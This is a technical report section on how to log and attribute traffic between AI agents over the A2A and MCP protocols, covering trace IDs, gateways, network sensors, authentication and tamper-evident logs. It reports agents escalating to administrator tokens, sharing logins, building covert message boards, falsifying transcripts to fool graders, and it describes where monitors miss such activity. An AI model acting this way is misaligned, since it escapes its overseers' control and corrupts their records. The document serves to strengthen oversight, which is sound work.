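### What the protocols require and what they leave to operators

The table sorts the rules that matter most for monitoring.

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 revision |
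|---|---|---|
| Required | Login check on every request; message ID and role; unique task ID | Protocol version and client capabilities on every request; method and tool name in headers over HTTP |
| Recommended | Logs of security events; audit trails for sensitive operations; references to earlier tasks; trace identifiers | Names of the client and server software |
| Left to the operator | Which messages to keep; who may see which tasks; how to record the original principal | Whether to store calls and results; how to name handles; whether to send trace identifiers |

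A2A requires a server to check each request against the login requirements on its card, but the card doesn't have to list any.

The A2A specification recommends logging failed logins, refused permissions and suspicious requests. It also suggests watching for unusual patterns, such as rapid task creation or excessive cancellations. It does not list ordinary successful exchanges, although unsanctioned coordination can consist almost entirely of them. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a login that worked as configured, so a log of failed logins would not have shown it.

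A2A's privacy rules, however, tell operators to minimise logging of sensitive or personal data, and ban credentials and personal data from logs unless they are necessary and properly protected. These rules are sensible, but a company that follows them by discarding all message text may also discard the only evidence that one agent instructed another.

### How trace identifiers join the records

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines the common format for the shared identifier in a trace. The format combines a trace ID, which stays the same from start to finish, with the ID of the current step, or span.

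The purchasing agent's software sends the trace ID and its own span ID with its question. The supplier's software keeps the trace ID, creates a new span ID for its step, and records the purchasing agent's span as the parent. The supplier's MCP server does the same when the supplier's agent calls it. An investigator can then arrange the steps as a tree and see which request led to which.

In an example MCP call published by the Model Context Protocol project, the identifier is a single line consisting of a version number, a 32-character trace ID, a 16-character span ID and a flag that indicates whether the caller may have recorded the step. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save storage, which is fine for finding slow software but could easily lose a rare unsanctioned exchange.

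Software usually adds the identifier without involving the language model. If an agent sends an unauthorised message through the same software, that message should carry the identifier too, and the monitor can use it to identify which assigned task the agent was working on.

The identifier has to be passed on at each handover, and the conventions for carrying it differ. MCP puts it in the request's metadata. For A2A, the A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends HTTP headers, while Splunk, a monitoring company, puts it in the message metadata. If the manufacturer's software writes it in one place and the supplier's software looks in the other, the trace breaks between the two companies. It also breaks if the supplier starts a new trace for each request it receives.

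It therefore helps to log more than one ID. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* advises both client and server to record task, session and trace IDs. A2A 1.0 objects have no session ID, and the context ID is the closest equivalent.

A trace shows which step led to which, but it doesn't name the person or company behind the first one. Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on agent traffic in Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), proposes attaching the ID of the user who delegated authority. The ID would travel in a companion field called baggage. This could fill the gap in A2A's delegation chains wherever every system passes the field along, but a system along the way could still drop or change the ID.

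The names of the log fields are less settled than the trace format. OpenTelemetry has been developing conventions for agents and MCP, which is difficult because tool arguments have a different structure every time and an agent's reasoning doesn't fit a fixed schema (Greptime, *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release.

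OpenTelemetry's list of MCP fields includes a session ID, which the newest version of MCP no longer supplies. OpenObserve advises recording the tool name under "gen_ai.tool.name", because the more obvious "mcp.tool.name" isn't part of the convention. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing monitoring software should keep its old field names by default and offer the new ones as an option. Two companies can therefore follow OpenTelemetry and still record the same event under different names, so a security team should store the version of the conventions with each record.

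### The invoice check as a log

The eight records below follow one invoice check, including a question to the haulier. The identifiers are invented and shortened. The third column shows what the protocols carry in standard form, with optional fields in italics, and the fourth shows what the operator has to add.

| No. | Kept by | Event and standard fields | Fields the operator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
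| 1 | Manufacturer | Agent Card request: name "Invoice Desk", version 2.1, skill "check-invoice" | Time 09:00:00; requesting agent purchasing-01; saved copy of the card |
| 2 | Manufacturer | A2A message: ID m-81, role "user", text "Does invoice 2291 match your order?", *notification address*, *trace 4bf9* | Time 09:00:01; sender purchasing-01; receiver Invoice Desk; principal: manufacturer; permitted job: invoice checks |
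| 3 | Supplier | A2A task: ID t-7, *context c-3*, state "submitted", *trace 4bf9* | Time 09:00:02; login account manufacturer-ap; receiving agent invoice-02; opening message m-81 |
| 4 | Supplier | MCP call: method "tools/call", tool "find_order", argument "invoice 2291", *client name*, *trace 4bf9* | Time 09:00:03; calling agent invoice-02; parent task t-7 |
| 5 | Supplier | MCP result: type "complete", content "order ord-558" | Time 09:00:04; note that "ord-558" is a handle |
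| 6 | Supplier | A2A message to the haulier: ID m-12, role "user", text "Has order ord-558 arrived?", *trace 4bf9*; reply: task h-40 | Time 09:00:05; sender invoice-02; receiver Delivery Desk; parent task t-7; permitted job: delivery queries |
| 7 | Manufacturer | Push notification: task t-7, context c-3, state "completed" | Time 09:00:09; receiving agent purchasing-01 |
| 8 | Manufacturer | Task request: task t-7; reply: artifact "Invoice 2291 matches order and delivery" | Time 09:00:10; requesting agent purchasing-01 |

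The trace ID connects the manufacturer's question in record 2 to the supplier's database query in record 4 and to the haulier in record 6. Without it, the only link from task t-7 to task h-40 is the parent task that the supplier's operator wrote into record 6. If the operator had left that out too, an investigator would have to match the records by time and order number. This might work for a single check, but it would be much harder with hundreds running at once.

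If the artifact in record 8 also told the purchasing agent to approve the supplier's next ten invoices without reading them, every identifier and state in the table would stay the same. The attempt would be visible only in the artifact's text, and it would take later records to show whether the purchasing agent complied.

No protocol supplies the field for an agent's permitted job, so the company has to fill it in from wherever it keeps its rules, such as the policy unit in the orchestrator design by Adimulam and colleagues. Without this field, the log can show that the supplier's agent contacted the haulier's agent, but not whether the supplier had allowed it to.

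### The fields a log needs

To reconstruct who asked whom to do what, a log needs at least the following fields.

| Field | What it helps establish | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The order of events | Operator |
| Sending agent and login account | Who asked | Operator, partly from login records |
| Receiving agent and address | Whom it asked | Operator, partly from the Agent Card |
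| Principal and permitted job | Whose authority applied, and its limits | Operator |
| Operation or tool name | The kind of request | Protocol |
| Message text, arguments and linked files | What the sender asked for | Protocol, except for files behind links |
| Message, task and context IDs; handles | Which conversation it belonged to | Protocol |
| Trace ID and parent span | Which earlier step led to it | Optional in both protocols |
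| Final state, and the artifact or result | What came of it | Protocol |

The agent fields should identify each running instance. If the log records only "purchasing agent", fifty instances look the same as one busy instance, which would hide agent copying.

Message text is the hardest field to keep because it takes up the most space and often includes personal or commercial secrets. One compromise is to store the text separately under stricter access rules and put a hash (a short code computed from the text) in the main log. Analysts could then check whether two agents sent exactly the same text without having to read it themselves, but they would need the original to find out what the agents asked for.

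## Where can the traffic be watched, and what does each place see?

A company can monitor agent traffic in the agent's software, at a gateway, on the network, or at the remote agent or tool server. Software at either end of an exchange can record its full text. A gateway or network sensor can monitor many agents at once, but only when their traffic reaches it.

Encryption accounts for much of the difference in what can be seen from each place. Agents usually reach remote systems over HTTPS, which encrypts traffic using a standard called TLS. A sensor between the two ends can record addresses, sizes and times but can't read the messages. To read them, a company has to install a proxy that decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again before passing it on.

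| Place | Content | Identity | Timing and volume | Who controls it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Full text, and often the agent's reasoning | Running instance and its assigned task | That agent's traffic only | Agent's operator | Agents whose software keeps no log |
| Gateway | Full text, if the operator stores it | Login account | All agents that use the gateway | Company or vendor that runs it | Direct and local connections |
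| Network, without decryption | None | Addresses, and often the server's name | All connections that pass the sensor | Network's operator | Local connections, devices elsewhere, all message text |
| Network, with decryption | Full text of decrypted connections | User and device, if the proxy can match them | All connections that pass the proxy | Network's operator | Local connections and devices elsewhere |
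| Remote agent or tool server | Requests received and replies sent | Caller's login account | All callers of that server | Remote operator, often another company | The caller's reasons and its other contacts |

### Inside the agent's own software

The software that runs the manufacturer's purchasing agent handles each message before encryption and each reply after decryption, so it can log the text, the instance that sent it, and the job that instance was doing.

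Monitoring on the agent's machine is also the only way to cover local MCP connections. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes how a client can start an MCP server as a separate program on its own machine and exchange messages with it directly. These messages never cross the network. If the supplier's agent queried its invoice database this way, the supplier's network sensors would not record the query itself.

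The main weakness is coverage, because a security team would have to set up logging in every agent program that employees use. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* notes that records from one program never amount to a full inventory. Some agents are also unknown to the security team. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a tool that scans Windows computers for unapproved agents. A commercial coding agent left traces in its installation records, settings and history, while a home-made agent, a short Python script, left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell. In a small test on one workstation, the tool found each of 12 artificial agents in most runs. In a separate experiment, only about one scan in three caught an agent that was active intermittently.

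An agent may also be able to change its own log. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that an agent's software writes the transcript into files that the agent's tools can modify. Some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified entries in their transcripts. A separate program can do the recording instead. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes one that sits between the client and a local MCP server and records whether each call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. This only helps if the agent lacks permission to change that program's records.

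### At a gateway

A company can use a gateway to log traffic from many agents in one place. Agents connect to the gateway, which checks each request and opens its own connection to the destination. The gateway can therefore read the text without a separate decrypting proxy. Errico and colleagues recommend a gateway as a single point for enforcing rules.

*GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven MCP gateways and finds two main designs. Some give the agent one long list of every available tool, while others make it search for the tools it needs. Search logs could help a monitor, because they might show that an invoice agent had looked for a payroll tool even if it never called one.

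An A2A gateway can check the caller's login, compare it with the agent the caller is trying to reach, and limit the number of requests. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) suggests logging request identifiers and outcomes but not, by default, sensitive task content. This protects trade secrets, but the log would then omit any unauthorised instructions in a message's text.

A gateway may also forward something different from what it checks. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, found that a security rule in one open-source gateway could inspect an incomplete copy of a request while the gateway forwarded all of it. The developers have since changed the software so that a rule can check whether its copy is complete, and logging the result would also make sense. Lin, writing for a gateway vendor, reports that a release of the vendor's product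 rewrites the addresses in Agent Cards, so a card saved behind that gateway would differ from the one the supplier published.

The larger problem is traffic that never reaches the gateway. An agent that knows a server's address may be able to connect directly unless the network blocks the connection. Cloudflare, a network security vendor, lets companies block connections to remote MCP servers outside their approved portal.

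### How much traffic passes through gateways?

Some companies send agent work through gateways. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Uber built an MCP gateway and a registry of tools, and that more than 1,500 agents are active there each month and run over 60,000 times a week. The figures don't show how many of these runs used the gateway, and one very large engineering company is weak evidence of typical practice.

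Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) gives a broader but less direct measure. Stacklok, which sells an MCP platform, surveyed 300 senior technical leaders at large companies in December 2025, and 55% said their organisation applied audit logging and monitoring to MCP. Only 41% had MCP in production, so some of the 55% were presumably describing pilots or plans. The survey covered logging in general, which a company can do without a gateway.

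According to IT Brief UK, the security vendor Netskope found that the number of users reaching remote MCP servers rose 250% over ten weeks.

None of these figures gives the share of MCP or A2A traffic that passes through gateways. That share would be hard to measure even inside one company, because a gateway logs only the traffic that passes through it. The company would also need an independent count of direct and local connections.

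### At the remote agent or tool server

The remote end can record what a request caused. For example, the supplier's MCP server can log which database query it ran and which invoices it returned. Cloudflare considers the server the most complete source of information about a tool's execution.

A server can also compare all of its callers, which is useful when agents communicate through shared storage. OpenAI's agents turned a software repository into a message board. The repository received posts from all of them, while each agent's transcript covered only what that agent wrote and read.

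The server usually identifies callers by their login accounts, so it may not be able to distinguish agents that share an account. It may also have no record of why a call was made. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial company whose MCP tools had no fields for a call's case, session or origin. The developers had to change every tool's interface before they could follow a case through the logs.

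In trade between companies, the remote end usually belongs to someone else. The manufacturer can ask the supplier for its records, or require them in a contract, but it can't inspect them whenever it likes.

### On the network

A network sensor needs no cooperation from the agent's software, so it can detect unregistered agents. But without decryption, the manufacturer's sensor would record only that one of its machines contacted the supplier's server at 09:00:01, and the size and timing of the data sent each way. It would not record the supplier's later question to the haulier, because that connection doesn't pass through the manufacturer's network.

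Canale and Soulis list further limits. The sensor can't identify which program on a computer opened a connection, so an approved agent and an unapproved script that use the same model provider look alike. It also misses laptops outside the company's network and models that run entirely on one machine. The server's name, which TLS has traditionally left readable, is becoming harder to obtain because a newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides it, although other visible data, such as the server's address, can still reveal it.

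Traffic volume can be informative even without decryption. A sensor could have recorded the surge in traffic that knocked OpenAI's software repository offline in July, but it couldn't have shown that the agents were leaving each other messages, because fetching software from the same repository was part of their normal work.

Decryption removes much of this uncertainty. According to Forkast, Cloudflare's proxy recognises MCP in decrypted traffic by its protocol headers and message patterns. A company can then log the tool calls and block those it hasn't approved. But it has to make each device trust the proxy and take on the legal and computing burden of reading its employees' traffic.

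### Sohail's test of intrusion detection

Many companies already run intrusion detection systems, which search network traffic for signs of attack. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tested how two common ones respond to MCP traffic. One worry was that they might wrongly flag agents as malware, which often contacts its operator's server at regular intervals (called beaconing).

Sohail simulated eleven traffic profiles. Seven imitated MCP, two malware, one a person browsing the web, and one routine automation. Each profile ran five times for 60 seconds under each of three conditions: encrypted, decrypted by a proxy, and sent without encryption. The runs totaled 165 minutes of traffic.

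The first tool, Suricata, compared the traffic with 44,236 active rules and produced no actionable alerts on MCP. Two MCP profiles triggered occasional alerts in the unencrypted condition, which Sohail traced to a missing header in the traffic generator. The paper reports an average of 0.25 alerts per run for these profiles, but five whole-number counts can't average 0.25, so a run may be missing from the data.

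The result suggests that these rules would rarely raise false alarms on ordinary MCP traffic. Sohail also argues that they would miss an agent misusing its tools, which is plausible because the rules contain no patterns specific to MCP. The study does not directly measure how much misuse they would miss, because none of the profiles represented an unauthorised tool call and the simulated malware triggered no alerts either.

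The second tool, RITA, scores how regularly two machines connect, from 0.0 to 1.0, and Sohail treats 0.8 or above as a sign of malware. RITA gave all eleven profiles 0.0. For the MCP profiles, Sohail attributes this to the irregular pauses while a language model works out its next step. This finding is of little use because the simulated malware also scored 0.0. Each malware run produced fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA to calculate a score, and RITA reports 0.0 in such cases rather than "unknown".

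The MCP runs may well have had the same problem. The faster malware profile sent about ten requests a second, or roughly 600 per run, but left fewer than 12 records, presumably because many requests shared a connection. If the paper's parameters are in seconds, the profile for a single MCP agent paused for about five seconds on average, so it made only about 12 requests per run. Irregular pauses also can't explain why another MCP profile scored 0.0, since it sent requests at highly regular intervals.

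The timing result therefore can't show whether RITA distinguishes agents from malware. A fair test would need runs long enough for the simulated malware to score high. It would also need to use the current version of MCP, because Sohail's traffic included the opening handshake that the July 2026 revision removed.

### What real agents' traffic gives away

Other researchers have recorded the traffic of working agents instead of simulating its timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that different agents leave recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of encrypted traffic. How useful these patterns are to a monitor depends on whether they reveal what an agent is doing as well as which agent it is.

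Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, from answering questions to attacking a practice website. They then tested 13 methods of analysing encrypted traffic, using packet sizes, directions and times, with the addresses hidden. All 13 classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly as benign or malicious, but a method that labelled every run benign would also have scored about 90%, because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious.

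Seven methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. One of the better methods, originally designed to recognise websites, caught 17 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 benign runs. Attacks on the practice website were the easiest to find because they produced distinctive network activity. Four methods caught nearly all of these attacks but none of the runs in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to get around the limits of their test environment. Writing malicious code produces network traffic much like that of ordinary programming.

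In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied teams of two to five agents, which makes their work more relevant to coordination. Their classifier used only encrypted traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The size of the dataset is unclear because the paper gives 2,838 team runs in its summary and 3,970 in its methods section.

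This result is strong for recognising known tasks, but it doesn't transfer easily to unsanctioned coordination. The classifier had trained on labelled examples of all ten tasks and only had to choose among them, and a side activity that agents invent wouldn't be one of the ten. The researchers also inferred the team's task only from traffic between the agents and their language model, without recording any messages between agents. They didn't test whether the agents were communicating about anything outside that task.

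### Labelling agent traffic

Sohail proposes labelling agent traffic to make it easier to recognise. When a client opens a TLS connection, it lists the protocols it supports in the ALPN field, which is normally readable without decryption. A standard entry such as "mcp/1.0" would let network equipment identify MCP connections and apply rules to them. A company could also count labelled connections that bypassed its gateway, which would help supply the missing traffic figures.

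A missing label doesn't rule out agent traffic, because the sender declares the label and an agent program that left it out could look like any other web client. Servers could reduce this problem by refusing unlabelled MCP connections, but only if their operators chose to do so. Encrypted Client Hello would also hide the label from sensors along the route.

Even an accurate label would identify only the protocol. If the purchasing agent used an approved MCP tool to recruit the payroll agent, its connection would carry the same label as an ordinary invoice check. Sohail also proposes detection rules that parse the structure of MCP messages. These rules could examine the tool calls, but only where the company can decrypt them.

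## Can a log prove which agent sent a message?

A log can usually prove which credential the sender of a message used, but that doesn't by itself prove which agent sent it. A credential is whatever a sender presents to log in, such as a password, token or cryptographic key. Several agents may share a credential, an intruder may have stolen it, or the operator may change the model behind an agent without changing the agent's credential.

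In the invoice check, the supplier's server logged a new task under the account "manufacturer-ap". An investigator reading that record might want to establish five facts:

- Credential: the request came with the manufacturer's valid login.
- Instance: purchasing-01 used the login, and not one of its copies.
- Model: a particular language model wrote the message.
- Authority: the manufacturer had given the agent this job.
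- Integrity: nobody has altered the record since.

The main authentication methods cover the credential well and the other four facts patchily.

### Signed Agent Cards

An impostor can copy a trusted Agent Card and change only the address, so that clients send their work to the wrong server. Signatures let clients detect this. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes how they work:

1. The supplier's software puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed field order and uniform spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
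2. It signs those bytes with a private key that only the supplier holds, and attaches the signature to the card.
3. The purchasing agent's software fetches the card, rebuilds the standard form and obtains the supplier's public key.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since the supplier signed it.

The client also has to know whose key it is. If it simply fetches the key from an address in the card, an impostor can supply both the card and the key. Lin therefore recommends a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, and what to do when a signer withdraws a key.

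Signatures are useful for archives too. AG2's *card signing*, a guide for agent developers, points out that TLS authenticates only a connection, whereas a signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it on. The manufacturer could keep the signed card and later show what the supplier had offered. A gateway that rewrites the address in the card would break the signature unless it signed the new version itself.

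A signed card proves that the holder of a particular key published it. It doesn't prove that the agent has the listed skills or will behave well, and it isn't evidence of who sent a later message. Signing is optional in A2A.

### OAuth tokens

OAuth is a standard for giving software limited access to a service. The purchasing agent's software reads on the supplier's card that the supplier accepts OAuth. It then proves its identity to an authorization server and asks for permission to request invoice checks. The server returns a token, a string that represents the software's identity and permissions and typically expires within minutes or hours.

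The software attaches this token to every A2A request. The supplier's server checks that the token is valid, current and intended for that server, then logs the client's name and an identifier for the token. It shouldn't log the token itself, because an ordinary token works for anyone who has it.

A token shows which credential was used and what permissions it carried. It identifies a running instance only if each instance has its own token. *A2A Protocol Security*, from the authentication vendor SecureW2, warns that A2A leaves credential management to implementers, so impersonation remains a risk without further controls.

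A token may be valid even though nobody meant to issue it. In June, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the company's software repository and obtained an administrator token with a valid signature. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. The repository accepted both tokens. A login record would have shown a valid administrator each time, but not which model was using the token.

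### Mutual TLS

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. It presents a certificate, in which a trusted issuer links a name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. *Integrate with A2A*, a guide to the mutual TLS tool certified, explains that each side then knows the other's verified identity before they exchange any A2A messages.

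With mutual TLS, the private key never crosses the network, so an intruder who copies a request can't use it to log in. Companies can also tie an OAuth token to the client's key, so that a stolen token doesn't work without the key. But mutual TLS covers only one connection. If the purchasing agent connects through a gateway, the supplier's server verifies the gateway's certificate and learns the agent's identity only if the gateway passes it on.

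Neither an ordinary OAuth token nor mutual TLS lets the supplier prove to an outsider what the manufacturer's agent wrote. The supplier can check that a message came from the manufacturer, but it could also invent a message and add it to its own log. Settling a dispute over what was sent would require the sender to sign each message and the recipient to keep the signature. A2A 1.0 defines signatures for Agent Cards but not for messages.

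### Token exchange

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth from 2020, can preserve the manufacturer's identity when the supplier's agent contacts the haulier's:

1. The supplier's agent receives the manufacturer's token along with the invoice question.
2. It sends that token and its own credential to an authorization server.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token for use with the haulier. The new token names the manufacturer as the party behind the request and the supplier's agent as the one acting for it.
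4. The haulier's server checks the new token and logs both names.

If the haulier's agent delegates again, another exchange can add another name. The standard also allows tokens that leave out the acting agent, and the haulier's log would then look as if the manufacturer had called directly. A company that wants evidence of the whole delegation chain has to require tokens that include the acting agents, and every organisation in the chain has to trust the servers that issue them.

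Token exchange gives the best evidence of authority among these methods, but it shows only that the server's rules allowed the request. The manufacturer may never have wanted anyone to ask the haulier. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) argues for tying permissions to a task rather than to an agent, because an agent can pursue a legitimate goal in an illegitimate way.

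An A2A agent can also pause a task to ask for permission. Ghumare notes that the pause authorises nothing, and that a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. AGNTCY points out that A2A doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. An operator that wants useful evidence should therefore log the exact wording of the request, who approved it, the task it applied to and when the approval expired.

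| Method | Credential | Instance | Model | Authority | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Card publisher's key | No | No | No | Of the card only |
| OAuth token | Yes | If each instance has its own token | No | Permissions of the client | No |
| Mutual TLS | Yes, at both ends | If each instance has its own key | No | No | In transit only |
| Token exchange | Yes | If the tokens identify instances | No | Original principal and acting agent, if included | No |

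None of these methods proves which model sent a message. The most direct evidence is usually a record kept by the system that ran the model. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could attribute about 95% of the attacking agents to OpenAI's internal research model because OpenAI supplied records of the runs, but they couldn't rule out that other models had contributed a little.

### A2ABREAK's search for gaps in the protocol

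Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses that remain in A2A even when every participant follows the rules and turns on every optional protection. Their system, A2ABREAK, used a language model to split the specification into 929 statements, of which 283 described states or transitions between them. After removing duplicates, it had a map of an A2A exchange with 37 states and 76 transitions. It then searched this map for sequences of permitted transitions that violated one of the protocol's security goals.

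Five searches produced 17 candidate weaknesses. An automated check rejected one, and the paper's first three authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, rejected 4 and found 1 duplicate, for a precision of 73.3% (11 of 15, excluding the duplicate). Lotfi and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map, and all nine weaknesses it proposed failed the same checks.

These reviewers were judging their own system, so outside confirmation would help. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found. The arithmetic gives that score only if A2ABREAK missed nothing, but the reviewers examined only what the system proposed, so they couldn't know what it had missed.

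The evidence is stronger for three of the weaknesses. The researchers built separate mathematical models of these, and a computer check reproduced each problem and confirmed that the proposed fix removed it. All three also leave gaps in an investigator's evidence.

A log can lose track of which agent made a request when the request passes through a delegation chain. Suppose the haulier's agent needs permission to look up a delivery. Its request travels back through the supplier's agent to the purchasing agent, which asks an employee of the manufacturer. Nothing in the protocol identifies the agent that first asked, so the request appears to come from the purchasing agent. The log can show that the employee approved something, but not which agent the approval was for. A dishonest agent in the middle could also keep any credentials that pass through it. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed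 record of the chain, for example using token exchange.

If a conversation context has no owner, a stranger who logs in and knows the manufacturer's context identifier can insert text that shapes how the supplier's agent answers the manufacturer. If the log groups messages only by context identifier, the stranger's text looks like part of the manufacturer's conversation. The proposed fix ties each context to the client that created it and lets others in only with that client's permission.

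A log might show that the purchasing agent chose another agent because the other agent's card listed invoice checks, and that the task ended as "completed". Neither entry shows that the chosen agent had the skill or did the work. If it invented the result, the protocol would report no error. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that independent parties sign skill claims, but acknowledge that this wouldn't prove how an agent behaves when it runs.

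The researchers reported the lost identities and the ownerless contexts to A2A's maintainers, and the project's steering committee began working with them on changes to the specification. The paper doesn't mention an adopted fix, and it doesn't list the skill claims among the problems reported.

### Why each instance needs its own identity

OpenAI had listed poor attribution of agents' network activity among the risks its test environment should guard against. Yet many of its research agents shared a single login for the software repository, by design. When agents began leaving notes in the repository in May, the login showed that the author was one of many OpenAI agents, but not which one.

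OpenAI removed the shared login from new research runs on 5 and 6 July, but this didn't solve the attribution problem. Agents could apparently post on the main July board without logging in. They identified themselves with names they had made up, often based on their task numbers. Three, for example, went by 23619B, 23619E and 23619F.

On 13 July, an agent admitted accidentally posting under another agent's name and triggering an unwanted response. A different agent noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and agents had sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the roughly 63,000 readable messages on the board.

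These signatures could show that two messages came from holders of the same key, but not which running instance sent each one, because nobody outside the board had linked the keys to instances. They also helped only if recipients checked them, and Wijk and colleagues found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

A message's text is poor evidence of which agent sent it when the agents are copies, because two instances of the same model with the same task can write nearly identical messages. Wijk and colleagues identified authors mostly by searching the transcripts for the action that posted each message. They could do this because one company held the transcripts of almost all the agents involved. In trade between companies, no single party would normally have such a complete set.

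The platform that starts an instance should therefore give it a unique identifier and its own short-lived credential, and record both with the instance's principal, model version and task, and the agent or person that started it. If the supplier then reported a strange request, the manufacturer could trace it to one of its fifty purchasing agents and revoke that agent's credential without stopping the other forty-nine. The supplier would need to see only an opaque identifier, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to reveal how it organises its agents.

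Giving each agent its own credentials won't help much if agents can share them, as OpenAI's agents did with the logins they found. It is safer to keep the private key in separate software that signs in on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use the key but can't read or copy it.

### Did agents falsify OpenAI's logs?

Even a log that names the sender of every message is of little use if an agent can falsify it. About 7% of OpenAI's transcripts (at least 96 of them) contained falsified entries, which were small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues searched for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they warn that it would have been harder to spot.

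At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, usually to fool the program they expected to grade them, but fewer succeeded. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign in the agents' reasoning that the agents were trying to deceive people, and OpenAI reports little evidence that they were.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the two reports mean different things. The monitors may read a different record from the one the investigators had, although neither report explains how those records relate. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log entry after the system had stored it. An unaltered log can still be wrong if the information was false when the system stored it.

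The investigators' evidence fits the second explanation fairly well. They found no agent that succeeded in changing its transcript after the fact, though they couldn't rule it out. I still give their finding more weight than OpenAI's statement, because they provide a count and examples, while OpenAI gives a single sentence about its own systems.

The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, in which they often stated openly what they were trying to do. The investigators could therefore compare that reasoning with the recorded actions.

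### Recording outside the agent's reach

The simplest protection against falsified logs is to keep a separate record that the agents can't edit. Some of OpenAI's agents realised they could edit log files inside their own containers (the closed-off environments they ran in), but that those files weren't the authoritative record. A few of them still deleted entries because they thought it might help.

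A second record kept elsewhere can expose false reports. If the purchasing agent's transcript shows a question about an invoice, but the supplier's server logged a request for price lists, at least one of the records is wrong. To hide the request, an agent would have to falsify both records, and it should not be able to alter the supplier's log.

Hash chains make later changes to a log detectable. The logging system computes a hash of each record together with the hash of the record before it:

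hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1)

H is a function whose output, called a hash, changes completely if even one character of its input changes. If someone edits record 3 of the eight in the invoice check, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash, because each depends on the one before.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter a record and recompute all the later hashes in well under a second, so the operator has to deposit the latest hash regularly with somebody else. The manufacturer and the supplier could, for example, exchange hashes every hour without revealing any message text. A forger could not then change an old record and still arrive at the deposited hash. Records added since the last deposit remain unprotected, so shorter intervals are better.

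A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the system stored it, or that the system recorded everything. Most of the transcripts in the OpenAI case were missing a small amount of activity, partly because containers had restarted. If the sender numbers its messages, a missing number reveals a gap, but investigators still have to find out whether a crash or an agent caused it.

### Standards for agent identity

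Most current work on agent identity adapts standards that companies already use for people and ordinary software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, has working groups on identity for software services. One of their proposals, transaction tokens, would carry the original requester's identity through a chain of services inside one organisation. A related proposal covers chains that span organisations, which is closer to the invoice check.

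Other IETF documents deal with A2A directly but have less standing. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and it was due to expire on 1 September 2026 unless renewed. It proposes Agent Cards that clients can verify cryptographically and that reveal only some of an agent's skills to each client. It criticises A2A implementations for having no cryptographic verification of an agent's identity. That is somewhat overstated, since A2A has had an optional field for card signatures since July 2025.

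In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, published a paper on identity management for AI agents. It concluded that existing standards work reasonably well for agents inside one organisation, but less well when agents delegate to other agents across organisations. It also argued that an agent should have its own identity and show that it is acting on a user's behalf, instead of logging in as the user. A log could then show whether a request came from an employee or the employee's agent.

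The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software agents in February 2026. NIST asked companies how they identify agents, delegate authority to them and keep tamper-resistant records of what they do. It was seeking comments on a possible demonstration project, and the paper set no requirements.

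## How would recruiting and instructing show in the traffic?

Recruiting would show mainly in which agents contact each other, so a monitor can look for it without reading much text if its log identifies each running agent. Instructing would show mainly in the content of the messages, so the monitor usually has to read them to find it. All the signs of recruiting and instructing also have innocent explanations.

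### Traffic as a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. An analyst can turn agent traffic into a graph by making each running agent a node and each message or task a link from sender to receiver. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a proposed system for finding anomalies in teams of agents, also treats tools as nodes. Each link records the time, the message text and any tool arguments. The system labels nodes and links separately, which is sensible because an honest agent can pass on a bad message.

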